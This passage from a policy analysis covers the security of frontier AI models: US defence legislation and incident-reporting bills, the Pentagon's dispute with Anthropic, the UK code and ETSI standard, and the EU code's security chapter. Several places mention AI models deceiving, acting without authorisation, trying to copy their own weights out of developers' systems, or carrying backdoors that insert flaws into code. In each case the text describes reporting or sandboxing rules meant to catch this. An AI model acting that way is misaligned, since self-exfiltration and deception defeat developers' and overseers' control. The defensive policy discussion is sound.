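The first of these claims is about effort, while the other two are about results and so need better evidence. ARI claimed no credit for the remaining two provisions, which makes its list a little more believable.

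Still, the list does little to meet the tests of influence. It appeared after the text was final and gives no date for ARI's advocacy, so it doesn't show whether ARI made its request before the committees drafted Section 1513. It also includes no draft clause to compare with the statute. Some of the section's most distinctive features, such as the link to CMMC and the duty to weigh the cost of delay, look more like the work of committee staff or companies than of a group campaigning for safeguards. That is a guess from the wording, and ARI may have accepted those features to get the rest of the section.

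Kraus, the Congressional Research Service and Crowell & Moring all describe Section 1513 without mentioning ARI. None of them independently confirms that ARI had a role in the law's origins, but the omission is only weak evidence against one because they were explaining the law itself.

The claim about Section 1533 is even harder to check. "Conference" normally means a formal committee of members from both chambers who reconcile their bills. Greenberg Traurig's *The Substantial Impact of the Fiscal Year 2026 National Defense Authorization Act* says that Congress did not set one up for this act. Leaders of the House and Senate armed services committees negotiated the final text instead, and ARI presumably means those talks by "conference". An official statement explains the agreement, but such statements normally record which chamber a provision came from, not which outside group defended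 it.

To support ARI's claim, a legislator or aide would need to confirm that negotiators had considered dropping Section 1533 and that ARI helped change their minds. Without that confirmation, the section's survival is weak evidence of ARI's influence, particularly because Congress added unusually many AI provisions to the bill that year. ARI very probably lobbied for both sections, but it has not shown that either would have failed without its help.

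### Proposals to make suppliers report incidents

Section 1513 requires the framework to cover incident reporting but does not define an incident or set a deadline for suppliers to report one. In 2026, legislators proposed several ways to supply these details.

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, introduced the first, S. 4656, on 2 June. The U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026) would require a reporting clause in the Pentagon's contracts with suppliers of frontier models. New contracts would need the clause starting 30 days after the bill became law, and the Pentagon would have 90 days to add it to existing ones. The defence secretary would decide which models count as frontier models.

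A supplier would have 72 hours to report the theft of model weights, an approach by foreign spies, a compromised supply chain or poisoned training data. The supplier would have seven days to report a serious vulnerability or "materially concerning" model behaviour, such as deception or unauthorised action. The Pentagon would pass the reports to the National Security Agency's AI Security Center and US Cyber Command, among others, and notify Congress within seven days.

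The definition of theft is unusually broad. It covers a model's attempt to copy its own weights out of the developer's systems, and credible evidence that someone has attempted a theft. A developer would therefore have to report some failed attempts. This would give the Pentagon a better picture of who is trying to steal models, which RAND's researchers found hard to establish from public cases. It could also flood the Pentagon with reports of routine attacks, so a lot would depend on the guidance it would have to issue on what is worth reporting.

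RAND's proposal for a federal regulator also had a 72-hour deadline. This is weak evidence of a link between the two, because existing defence contracts already give suppliers 72 hours to report many cyber incidents, and both probably followed that rule. The bill's mention of a model attempting to steal its own weights is much more distinctive, so it is a better starting point for tracing the bill's origins.

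In October, Gillibrand joined Banks in introducing a second bill, the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act. Vincent (2026) reports in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* that it would apply to companies that have Pentagon AI deals worth at least $100 million and meet other conditions. Besides reporting incidents within the same 72 hours or seven days, these companies would have to tell the Pentagon about their security practices and who has access to their model weights, and certify at least every 90 days that this information was still accurate.

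A regular certificate would give officials information about a developer's security before anything went wrong. It could also make executives more careful about what they claim, but the developer would still be describing its own defences, so the certificate would not replace an outside test.

The $100 million threshold is simpler to apply than the defence secretary's judgement under S. 4656, and it spares small suppliers the paperwork. But contract size is only a rough guide to security risk. A start-up with a $20 million contract could hold model weights that a foreign state badly wants, while a much larger supplier might provide only routine software.

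The two sponsors gave Vincent different reasons for the bill. Banks talked about insider threats and adversaries stealing American technology. Gillibrand warned that the Pentagon was deploying powerful AI without "commonsense guardrails". Reporting requirements address both concerns, which helps explain why a Republican and a Democrat could agree on them more easily than on limits to what the military may do with AI.

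Section 1501 of the House Armed Services Committee's cyber and technology proposals for the 2027 defence act would instead create a Pentagon programme to report, track, analyse and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities. Basumallik and colleagues describe the reporting provisions in that year's bills as applying within the department. Such a programme can catch problems with AI that the military already uses, but military users would probably have no way of knowing if someone stole the weights from the developer's servers.

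### The 2027 defence act and industry's requests

The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its version of the 2027 act on 16 June 2026, and the House passed its own on 22 July. The October bill came too late to be included in either version, so the quickest way for its sponsors to get it into law that year was through the negotiations between the two committees. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text on 8 December.

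Section 234 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) sets up a pilot programme on "automated data security posture management technologies" for AI systems. Such software searches an organisation's networks for sensitive data, checks who can reach it and flags anything left exposed. Under Section 1513, the Pentagon had already been asked to evaluate commercial tools for continuous monitoring, so the pilot could supply evidence for that section's framework. The pilot could help the department find training data that too many people can open, but it would do much less about a spy who has permission to open the data.

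Companies had their own requests for the 2027 act, and many had little to do with protecting models. In October the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the largest American business lobby, wrote to the leaders of both armed services committees. Its *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) supported a House provision to extend the 2015 law on sharing cyber threat information until 2035.

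The Chamber opposed a Senate proposal to restrict share buybacks and dividends at companies with defence procurement contracts, arguing that it would drive commercial firms away from defence work. It also objected to provisions in both bills that, by its account, would presume the government has broad rights to use any technical data contractors deliver. Contractors would need clear and convincing evidence to claim more restrictive terms.

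These objections matter for AI security because they affect how willing developers are to contract with the Pentagon. A developer might accept strict protection for its weights but refuse a contract that also weakened its rights over technical information. Each extra condition makes it more likely that some suppliers will refuse, so advocates of security terms are competing with other demands on the same suppliers.

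Other groups wanted the act to address how the military uses its AI systems as well as how it protects them. In *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, called for robust safeguards on safety, ethics and the Pentagon's legal obligations.

### Civilian agencies

Civilian agencies have taken a somewhat different approach from the Pentagon. In an April 2025 memo on buying AI, M-25-22, the White House budget office (OMB) told agencies to stop suppliers from training commercial models on non-public government data without permission, and to avoid depending on a single supplier. In a second memo that December, M-26-04, OMB told agencies to require truthfulness and "ideological neutrality" from the language models they buy. Neither memo was mainly about preventing the theft of a developer's weights.

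In January 2026, OMB withdrew its attestation rule for software suppliers and left security terms to each agency. Congress was ordering common requirements for military AI at almost the same time. A civilian agency can still demand strong protections, but a small one has far less bargaining power than the Pentagon, and a developer may face different terms from each agency.

Cloud authorisation provides a more uniform check. FedRAMP bases its requirements on SP 800-53 and approves a cloud service for use by many agencies. If an agency sends tax records to a model through an approved service, the required controls protect the records while the service handles them. The controls don't necessarily cover the separate network where the developer trained the model. RAND's design for federal authorisation was meant to close that gap.

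In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees called for a ban on Chinese open-weight models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure (*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, The Record, November 2026). Their report named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor among the American companies using such models, and warned that removing the models later would take years. The chairs also wanted the United States to build up its own open models.

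Congress had already restricted some government purchases and uses of AI. Section 1532 of the 2026 act bars the Pentagon from using or buying AI from the Chinese company DeepSeek, subject to case-by-case waivers, and another section orders intelligence agencies to remove DeepSeek's software. Basumallik and colleagues recall that an earlier defence act, for fiscal year 2019, effectively banned the government from using equipment made by Huawei and ZTE.

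A ban on using Chinese models in contract work would reach further than a ban on the government's own use. A contractor's programmers might write an agency's software with a coding tool built on a Chinese model, even if the agency never runs the model itself. The chairs' concern is reasonable here, because a model with a hidden backdoor could insert flaws into the code.

A model's country of origin is a poor substitute for testing its security. An American company can run a Chinese model's downloaded weights on its own servers without sending data to China, so the main danger is in how the model behaves. American models can also be trained on poisoned data, which a ban on Chinese models would not prevent. A ban would also be difficult to enforce, because developers often fine-tune an open model and build it into a product under another name. An agency would need suppliers to disclose which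 models their products contain, and many contractors may not know.

The ban would also have a drawback, since the chairs' own report found that companies choose these models because they are cheap, easy to customise and work well. The ban is probably still justified for military or intelligence work, but it is harder to justify for a contractor that uses a Chinese model to sort public documents on an isolated computer.

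### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The US government can also punish suppliers that set conditions of their own. Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon refused to accept any restrictions. The dispute escalated in February 2026, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

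In May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to put their AI on classified networks "for lawful operational use". Anthropic was not among them, according to Vincent.

Courts have disagreed about the government's actions. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. But on 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, November 2026) explains that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic requested a rehearing (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, October 2026),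 but the ruling still stood in mid-November.

The Pentagon makes a serious argument that a commander needs to know a system will work during an operation, and that a supplier able to change or restrict a model could interfere with lawful orders. On this view, elected officials and the courts should decide what the military may do, and a company that disagrees with their decisions can decline the contract.

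Almost every developer that supports its model can influence it. Developers update models to fix vulnerabilities and block new jailbreaks, the kinds of protection that Section 1512 asks the Pentagon to have. If that ability is a security risk, many suppliers pose it to some degree. The Pentagon could answer that the other companies had agreed to lawful use, so it had less reason to fear that they would withhold or change a model in a dispute. The security assessment would then depend partly on whether a supplier is willing to accept the Pentagon's terms.

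Advocates who rely on purchasing rules face a difficulty because Section 1513 leaves the defence secretary to decide what counts as a risk, how to weigh it against delay and what to require of suppliers. Officials could use that discretion to demand better protection for model weights, but they could also treat a developer's limits on use as a defect in its product. A June 2026 presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to speed up the adoption of leading models from multiple vendors. Having more suppliers makes the military less vulnerable if one fails, but also makes it easier to replace a company that won't accept the military's terms.

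Advocates who want limits on military AI that do not depend on a supplier's bargaining power need legislation. Gillibrand's June bill would bar the Pentagon from using AI to track people in the United States or build dossiers on them, with exceptions that include cyber defence and specific threats to its personnel or bases. It would also ban autonomous weapons, except for a list of mainly defensive systems. These limits would apply whichever company supplied the model, so a defence secretary could not avoid them by switching vendors.

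## The UK code for AI cyber security and the ETSI standard

British civil servants drafted a security code for AI and then asked outsiders to comment. The comments changed a good deal of the wording but very little of the plan, which was to publish a voluntary code and then turn it into an international standard. The government chose the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), a nonprofit standards body, for the second step.

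The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published its draft code on 15 May 2024. The draft built on guidelines that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and its American counterpart, CISA, had issued six months earlier with the endorsement of agencies from 18 countries. DSIT's *A call for views on the cyber security of AI* also drew on a survey of 350 businesses that used AI or were considering it. The survey found that 47% had no security practices specific to AI. It also found that 39% did not expect AI companies to build particular security features into their products, while 33% were unsure.

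DSIT considered stronger measures but put them off. It wanted more evidence and more international agreement before regulating, and it thought industry should lead any certification scheme. It also dropped the idea of a form for developers to tell customers how they had secured a product, because of the burden and possible legal liability.

### Who answered, and what 80% support means

The consultation closed on 9 August with 123 responses. DSIT's *Government response on AI cyber security* (2025) reports that 68% came from organisations, many of them trade or membership bodies. Of the 72 organisations that said where they were headquartered, 54% were in the UK and 26% in North America.

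Of the 116 respondents who answered the main question, 80% supported the plan and 11% opposed it. But DSIT asked about the code and the global standard in a single question, so respondents could not support one and oppose the other. Among the opponents who gave reasons, some saw no need for a new standard, while others wanted compulsory requirements immediately.

The percentages count each response once, however many firms it represents. techUK (2024), a large association of technology companies, told DSIT that most of the members who contributed to its response saw no need for a new national code. That response was one of 116, less than 1%, so those members' objections could hardly affect the total.

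Support for the individual principles ranged from 83% to 90%, but only 45% of respondents considered the level of detail sufficient, while 32% did not. DSIT wrongly called the 45% a majority and cited it as one reason for not adding detailed sub-provisions. It responded to the complaint instead by commissioning the company Kainos to write an implementation guide.

### What changed in the text

DSIT kept all 12 draft principles but retitled some. It added a thirteenth on disposing of data and models, partly because respondents had asked for it. It also replaced the term "data controller", which already has a meaning in data protection law, with "data custodian".

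The final code weakened some of the draft's duties. The draft had required non-AI safeguards on a model's outputs, similar to the fixed controls that Perplexity and the Future of Life Institute later recommended to NIST. The final code instead says that developers or operators "should" make human oversight possible. DSIT also removed a recommendation for red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws, after some respondents called the testing provisions too prescriptive. It kept the advice to use independent testers.

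The final code strengthened other duties. It requires operators to log system and user actions, whereas the draft had recommended logging a system's inputs and outputs. Developers must now publish cryptographic hashes, digital fingerprints that let customers check whether anyone has altered a model's files. Under a new provision, developers "shall put proportionate protections in place" where model weights could be confidential. The code leaves developers to decide what is proportionate. RAND's security levels are an attempt to work that out.

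DSIT explained its changes almost provision by provision, far more than NIST did after its consultation on AI agents. These explanations are good evidence that comments changed the text, but they don't identify the commenters. For example, BCS, the professional body for IT, joined a DSIT round table and sent a submission (Penketh (2024), in *BCS, The Chartered Institute for IT's submission*), but it could not use DSIT's response to prove that it had caused any particular change.

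Some respondents wanted provisions on ethics, bias or wider safety, but DSIT ruled these subjects out of scope and said that other teams in the department dealt with them. Peter Kyle gave much the same answer a few weeks later, when critics objected to the renaming of the AI Safety Institute.

### Stages and duties

DSIT published its *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* on 31 January 2025. It covers AI systems that organisations intend to use, but not those that academics build only for research. In the code, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation. The code is voluntary, so its requirements apply only to organisations that want to say they follow it.

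| Stage | Principles | Example of a requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Design | 1–4: staff awareness, secure design, threats and risks, human responsibility | Give the system only the permissions it needs on other systems |
| Development | 5–9: assets, infrastructure, supply chain, records, testing | Record where public training data came from |
| Deployment | 10: communication with users | Tell users where and how the system uses and stores their data |
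| Maintenance | 11–12: updates, monitoring | Supply security patches where possible |
| End of life | 13: disposal | Securely delete data and configuration details |

The code divides most of the work among three roles. Developers create or adapt a model or system, and have to test it before release, keep records of how they built it and provide updates. System operators deploy it in their own infrastructure or for a client under contract. They test it before launch, keep logs and inform users. Data custodians control who may use the data, keep it accurate and intact, and have to make sure the system's intended use suits the data's sensitivity. One organisation can have several roles, but a company that only resells models probably falls outside the code.

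### Principle 7 for a council buying a chatbot

Suppose a council buys a chatbot from a software firm to answer residents' questions about housing benefit. The firm adapted a model made by a large AI company. Both companies are developers, and the council is a system operator.

Principle 7 covers the supply chain. The council has to follow secure purchasing and development processes for software, which in practice means finding out which model and other components the chatbot contains. If a component is poorly documented or poorly secured, the council has to record why it chose that component, assess the risk and add safeguards, such as stopping the chatbot from reading individual benefit records. It also has to share its written reasons with the chatbot's users in an accessible form.

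Principle 7 also requires developers and operators to re-run evaluations on any released model they intend to use. Few councils could do this themselves, so the council would probably pay the software firm or an outside tester to do it. The principle doesn't specify which evaluations to run or what result is good enough.

The council also has to tell residents before it updates the model. It can do that only if the AI company warns the software firm and the firm warns the council, so the council needs a notice clause in its contract.

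Another provision, under Principle 2, requires the council to investigate its supplier but only recommends making sure the supplier follows the code. The council could therefore comply fully while buying from a firm that ignores the code. It could prevent this by making the code a condition of the contract, which would give it a legal remedy if the firm broke the terms.

### From British code to European standard

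DSIT said it chose ETSI because industry has a key role there, the standards are free and the process is usually fast. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* appeared in April 2025, less than three months after the code. ETSI's committee on securing AI developed this first version as a technical specification. The specification kept the code's 13 principles and five stages, and Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Unveils New Baseline Requirements for Securing AI* counted 72 items that an organisation can track.

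A European Standard has more authority and needs wider approval. According to SecurityWorldMarket's *ETSI releases global EN standard for securing AI*, national standards organisations voted for this one. ETSI adopted it on 8 December 2025. National bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it and withdraw any conflicting national standards. Slovenia published its version on 6 January.

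The European Standard lists the same 13 principles as the British code, in the same order and almost the same words. DSIT had announced that it would submit the text, and Scott Cadzow's presentation on ETSI's AI work traces the specification to the UK consultation. Such clear evidence of a standard's origin is rare, though the influence here was mainly a government's.

Companies can still ignore the standard. A different committee, in the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, is writing the standards that support the EU's AI Act. However, ETSI has a companion document on how to assess whether a system meets its standard, so customers who want proof can point to a method.

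### Who can take part in ETSI

ETSI's members take part directly rather than through national delegations. Full and associate members can join technical committees, read drafts and propose text, but observers may not attend the technical groups or see drafts.

| Member | Annual fee | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit association of users, university or public research body | €2,100 | 3 |
| Micro-enterprise | €3,150 | 3 |
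| Small or medium-sized firm, other association | €6,300 | 3 |
| Company with over €8 billion in relevant turnover | €162,450 | 29 |

These figures come from ETSI's *Contribution classes*. The largest companies have nearly ten times as many votes as a consumer group, but they pay about €5,600 per vote, compared with €700 for the consumer group. Members' votes also matter less for a European Standard, because the national organisations give the final approval.

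Fees are therefore a poor explanation for the shortage of civil society groups. Staff time probably matters more. As a hypothetical example, if an expert costs a charity €100,000 a year and spends one day a week on standards, that time costs €20,000, almost ten times the lowest fee. A large company already employs security engineers and has a commercial reason to send them, since a standard that matches its existing products saves it money. A charity gets no such return and may find it hard to persuade donors to fund work on whether a standard says "shall" or "should".

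ETSI (2024) reported having 946 member organisations, of which 23% were small firms and 15% universities or researchers. EU law gives a special role to four organisations that represent consumers (ANEC), environmental groups (ECOS), trade unions (ETUC) and small businesses (SBS). They pay the lowest fee, can comment when ETSI approves a European Standard, and nominate a person to sit on its board. At the end of 2025 they together had 27 registered representatives for all of ETSI's work, according to ETSI (2025). SBS had 13 of these and ETUC had one. None of the four organisations exists specifically to work on AI.

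ECOS presented its case for broader participation to a working party of EU governments in June 2025. The Council of the EU published the presentation as *Role of societal stakeholders in standartisation and the need for more inclusiveness* (2025).

A group that can't afford to join ETSI can comment during the public enquiry through its national standards body. In Britain this is BSI, which puts its drafts online. But the structure of this standard was settled before the enquiry began, so DSIT's free consultation in 2024 was probably a better opportunity for a small British group than anything ETSI offered later.

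### Is anyone using it?

It is unclear how many public bodies follow the code. Adopters don't have to register, report or obtain a certificate, so even the government would need a survey to find out. DSIT said in 2024 that it intended to monitor uptake and judge whether the code was working. Its survey of 350 businesses could serve as a baseline, but it didn't cover practice in public bodies.

There is some evidence that official bodies promoted the code. The Local Government Association, which represents councils, briefed them on the draft in *Call for views on the cyber security of AI*. In February 2025 a Northern Ireland business advice site directed firms to the finished code in *New AI Cyber Security Code of Practice published* (2025). Neither page shows that any public body changed how it buys or runs AI.

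DSIT also promised to update the code to match ETSI's text, but the page for its *AI cyber security code of practice* (2025) lists no changes after the day of publication. This probably does little harm because the two texts are so similar, although a council could reasonably wonder which one to put in a contract.

### Should the code be compulsory?

The best argument for a voluntary code is that officials can publish one quickly, learn from it and legislate later. Britain did this with internet-connected consumer devices, publishing a voluntary code in 2018 and later making security requirements compulsory through the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act. DSIT also says that all major app store operators are implementing its voluntary code for app stores. A compulsory version of the AI code would burden small organisations. It would also be hard to enforce, because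 duties such as "proportionate protections" are too vague for a firm to know when it has broken the law.

DSIT also hoped that companies would compete on security. Its own survey makes that doubtful, since 72% of the businesses either expected no particular security features or weren't sure whether they did. Suppliers have little reason to spend money on features their customers don't ask for. Customers who read the code might learn what to ask for.

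No one checks compliance or penalises failure, either. RAND found self-assessment unreliable in other industries, and there is no obvious reason why AI suppliers would do better. The history of the consumer device code also supports this side, because the government eventually decided that a voluntary code was not enough.

The government meant the code to be only part of how it dealt with the most powerful models. In January 2025 it also promised binding requirements for the few companies that develop them. In a ministerial statement of 12 October, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, Narayan (2026) said that Britain could not rely solely on those companies to assess and manage the risks. A week later the government proposed an amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to help it learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to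 enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that secondary legislation and a consultation with industry will follow.

Making the whole code compulsory would probably be a mistake while so many of its terms are vague. There is a stronger case for requiring a few provisions that an inspector could check, such as keeping logs, testing before launch and publishing hashes. Public bodies could require these in their contracts without waiting for Parliament.

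## The security chapter of the EU code of practice

In January 2025, when Britain promised binding requirements for developers of the most powerful models, the EU had already legislated. Its AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, puts extra duties on companies that provide "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", which are the most capable models on the market. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The provider must evaluate the model, reduce any large-scale risks, report serious incidents, and provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure.

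The Act doesn't specify which attackers that protection should stop. A code of practice supplies the detail, and the European Commission published the final version on 10 July 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the code's safety and security chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models. The other two chapters cover transparency and copyright.

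A company must comply with the Act but does not have to sign the code. It can instead find another way to satisfy the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. According to *The General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2025), a guide by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the Commission offers signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty but does not presume that they have complied. A signatory could therefore follow the whole security chapter and still have to show that its protection is adequate.

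### Who wrote it

The AI Office appointed 13 outside experts to lead four working groups and draft the text. In the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2025), the experts say the office chose them partly for their independence, including their lack of financial interests. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired the group on technical measures, which covered security.

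An opening consultation received 427 submissions. The experts published a first draft on 14 November 2024 and received 354 survey responses to it. They published a second draft on 19 December, which received 336 responses, and a third on 11 March 2025. The Act required the final version by 2 May, but the experts finished it about ten weeks late.

Model providers also had their own meetings. The first was on 23 October 2024, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory (2025), so providers could make their case before a draft existed. For the last round, the European Commission offered dedicated workshops to providers and to representatives of member states. It said the chairs also planned workshops for civil society groups and for companies that build on other firms' models.

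### What a signatory promises

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out the final security commitment. A developer first writes a "Security Goal" that names the attackers it intends to stop. These must include non-state outsiders, insiders, and any other attackers the developer expects. The goal must also account for the current and probable future capabilities of the developer's models.

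The developer then adopts protections to meet that goal. It keeps a register of every device and location that holds the weights, and sets up alerts for any copying to a device it doesn't manage. It encrypts the weights in storage and in transit, and decrypts them only into memory that loses its data when the power goes off. Software and people need explicit permission to access the weights, and the developer reviews these permissions at least every six months. It also limits how fast data can leave through the interfaces that connect to the weights.

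To protect against insiders, the code lists background checks for staff and contractors who could obtain access, and training on how to recognise and report a threat. It also counts the models themselves as possible insiders. Developers have to run them in isolated environments (sandboxes) so that they can't copy themselves out, and check training data for signs of tampering.

To protect buildings and networks, the code calls for restricted entry to data centres, regular inspections for unauthorised people or devices, and software that detects intruders. It also lists confidential computing, which RAND introduces only at SL4, with the qualification "as appropriate".

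A company can replace any of the main listed measures if its alternative achieves the same objective. For example, if a developer's cloud supplier kept encryption keys in a different kind of secure hardware from the one the code names, the developer could keep that arrangement but would have to justify it in the report it sends to the AI Office before putting the model on the market. The report must also state the Security Goal and explain how the protections meet it. This is an advantage over the British code, which doesn't require anyone to explain their choices to a regulator.

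The commitment doesn't apply to a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. The reason, as in the debate over RAND's levels, is that a thief could use the open model instead. But the commitment doesn't explain how to compare a model that is better at biology with an open one that is better at programming. A developer could therefore choose a comparison that exempts a model still worth stealing.

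### How RAND's levels went from a minimum to an example

The first draft listed types of protection without saying how strong they had to be. Some respondents asked for more concrete measures, so the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2025) set a level. Signatories would have to withstand well-resourced and highly motivated non-state attackers, including insiders, "in line with the RAND SL3 benchmark". The draft encouraged but did not require them to go further if they expected states to try to steal their weights.

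Other respondents then complained that the security measures were too prescriptive. In response, the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* turned the measures into examples and made SL3 "or equivalent" the minimum. It also made SL4 compulsory for companies that could reasonably foresee attacks by capable states. In one example, it paired SL4 with a model that could fully automate cyberattacks on the scale of a state's hacking organisation, and included a note that protections that strong did not yet exist.

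| Version | Attackers every signatory must resist | Attacks by states | Listed measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second draft | Well-resourced non-state groups and insiders (SL3) | SL4 or above encouraged | Required |
| Third draft | The same (SL3 or equivalent) | SL4 required if the company foresees them | Examples |
| Final code | Non-state outsiders and insiders, at a strength the company sets | Covered if the company expects them | Required, unless an alternative achieves the same objective |

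The final code sets no minimum security level. It mentions RAND once, in the rules for the report to the AI Office. Developers must describe how closely their protections follow recognised standards or guidance, and Samwald and colleagues give RAND's 2024 report as one example. A developer can cite a different document, or cite RAND and explain that its own protections fall short of SL3.

The experts weakened some things, but the final list of measures is firmer than the one in the third draft. The March draft set a fixed target and let developers choose their methods, whereas the July text lists the methods, allows substitutes, and lets developers choose the target. The July approach is easier to inspect, because an official can check whether a register of devices exists much more easily than whether a company could hold off a crime syndicate. However, a company can implement every measure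 on the list and still lose its weights to a skilled attacker, because the list doesn't specify how well each measure has to work.

Two other protections were weaker in the final text than in earlier drafts. The second and third drafts covered unreleased research methods as well as weights, while the final commitment refers only to models and their physical infrastructure. The second draft called for frequent security reviews by an accredited outside body, and the third for regular independent reviews where needed to reduce large-scale risks. Under the final text, a developer needs outside reviewers only if its own expertise is inadequate. The developer makes that judgement first, although the AI Office can question it.

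The drafts are unusually good evidence of RAND's influence. RAND's report came out months before the second draft, and the experts used its terms and named it as the source. The final text is evidence of much less influence, because a company can fully comply without using RAND's scale.

### What companies, security firms and civil society wanted

In a confidential lobbying paper quoted in Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach" and a significant threat to AI innovation in the EU. Kroet (2025) reported in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* that the US government's mission to the EU also sent the Commission a letter opposing the code. Both objections were to the code in general, so they don't show that Meta or the US government asked for the removal of SL3.

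HackerOne, a security company that runs bug bounty programmes (rewards for people who report flaws), made more specific requests. *The EU's GPAI Code of Practice Highlights A Security-Centered Approach to AI*, published by HackerOne, reports that the company asked for adversarial testing, a process for disclosing vulnerabilities, and bug bounties, and that many of its recommendations appear in the final code. The final text does list frequent adversarial testing, secure channels for reporting flaws, and competitive bug bounties for public-facing systems.

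HackerOne's influence is less certain. Mondaq's summary of the first draft already lists continuous adversarial testing, so that idea was there before HackerOne commented on the draft. HackerOne's comments are more likely to have led to the inclusion of bug bounties, which appear in the second draft but not in the summary of the first. But bug bounties are standard practice in the software industry, and many other respondents could have suggested them. HackerOne also stands to gain customers from the requirement.

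Civil society groups mostly argued about whose interests the code should serve. Responding to the third draft, Gaia Marcus of the Ada Lovelace Institute said the code should properly reflect the interests of people who use AI products or are subject to them. Marcus compared general-purpose models to car engines, which regulators hold to safety standards instead of certifying each vehicle. By this argument, the rules for models need to be strong because a weakness in one model can spread to thousands of products.

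The experts explained the main changes in their second and third drafts, but attributed them to "stakeholders" or "respondents" without naming anyone. The final code has no such notes, so readers can't tell from it why the SL3 minimum disappeared between March and July or who asked for the change.

### Did the companies have privileged access?

On 30 April 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl said that technology companies "enjoyed structural advantages" in the drafting and had used them to weaken the rules. CADE's *Big Tech accused of undue influence over EU AI Code* lists Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI among the companies that the two groups said had privileged access.

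In June the groups complained separately to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions but can't overturn their decisions. They said that consultancies the Commission had hired to support the drafting had conflicts of interest (Kroet, *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*, 2025). They also said the Commission had not yet responded to their earlier criticism (Table.Media, *GPAI Code of Conduct*, 2025).

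Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) raised a third objection on 30 June. In *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, they wrote that the Commission was giving a few leading American companies privileged access as the process neared its end. Nearly 1,000 participants had taken part in the earlier rounds.

The Commission and the experts defended the process in general terms. In March, the experts said they wanted it to be as transparent and accessible as possible, and openly listed the provider workshops among its features. In July, in a statement accompanying the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, those responsible for the chapter said it incorporated feedback from providers, civil society and independent experts. They also mentioned difficult trade-offs and "challenging legal constraints". Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology,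 said the code was "co-designed by AI stakeholders" and aligned with their needs, in a press release quoted by ASIS International, an association of security professionals.

None of this answers the complaint about the consultancies, since the experts vouched only for their own independence. Virkkunen's remark could even support the critics' complaint that the code was too closely aligned with the needs of one group of stakeholders.

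There are good reasons to meet providers separately. They know which protections would disrupt their work, they may not want to discuss their defences in front of competitors and the public, and a voluntary code needs their signatures. These reasons justify technical workshops better than they justify private negotiations over a nearly finished text, when nobody else can respond to what the companies say.

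On security, the timing fits the critics' account. The SL3 minimum survived two drafts that all participants could read, then disappeared in the last round, when the alleged private access took place. But it's also plausible that the experts decided a code under EU law shouldn't depend on a scale that an American think tank could revise, or that the Commission's lawyers thought a fixed level went beyond the Act's word "adequate". The public evidence doesn't settle which explanation is right.

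### Signatures and enforcement

By 30 July 2025, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral and Anthropic had committed to signing the code, while Meta refused, according to *General-Purpose AI Code Of Practice (Working Groups 2, 3)*, a web page about the drafting. EPR's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Other Tech Corporations Sign Code of Practice* adds Amazon to the list and reports that the Commission and the AI Board, which represents member states, approved the code in August. The Act still applies to Meta, but because Meta never promised to send the AI Office the security report that the code requires, the office may have to ask for that information itself.

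The office couldn't compel anyone to answer during the first year, but it gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. Officials can demand documents, get access to a model and evaluate it, order a company to correct a problem, and impose fines, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. They can also restrict a model's access to the market, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

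Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million limit applies to companies with turnover below €500 million, so a small start-up could in principle owe far more than 3% of its turnover. A company with €50 billion in turnover could owe up to €1.5 billion. RAND's sketch of an American regulator capped fines at 2% of revenue.

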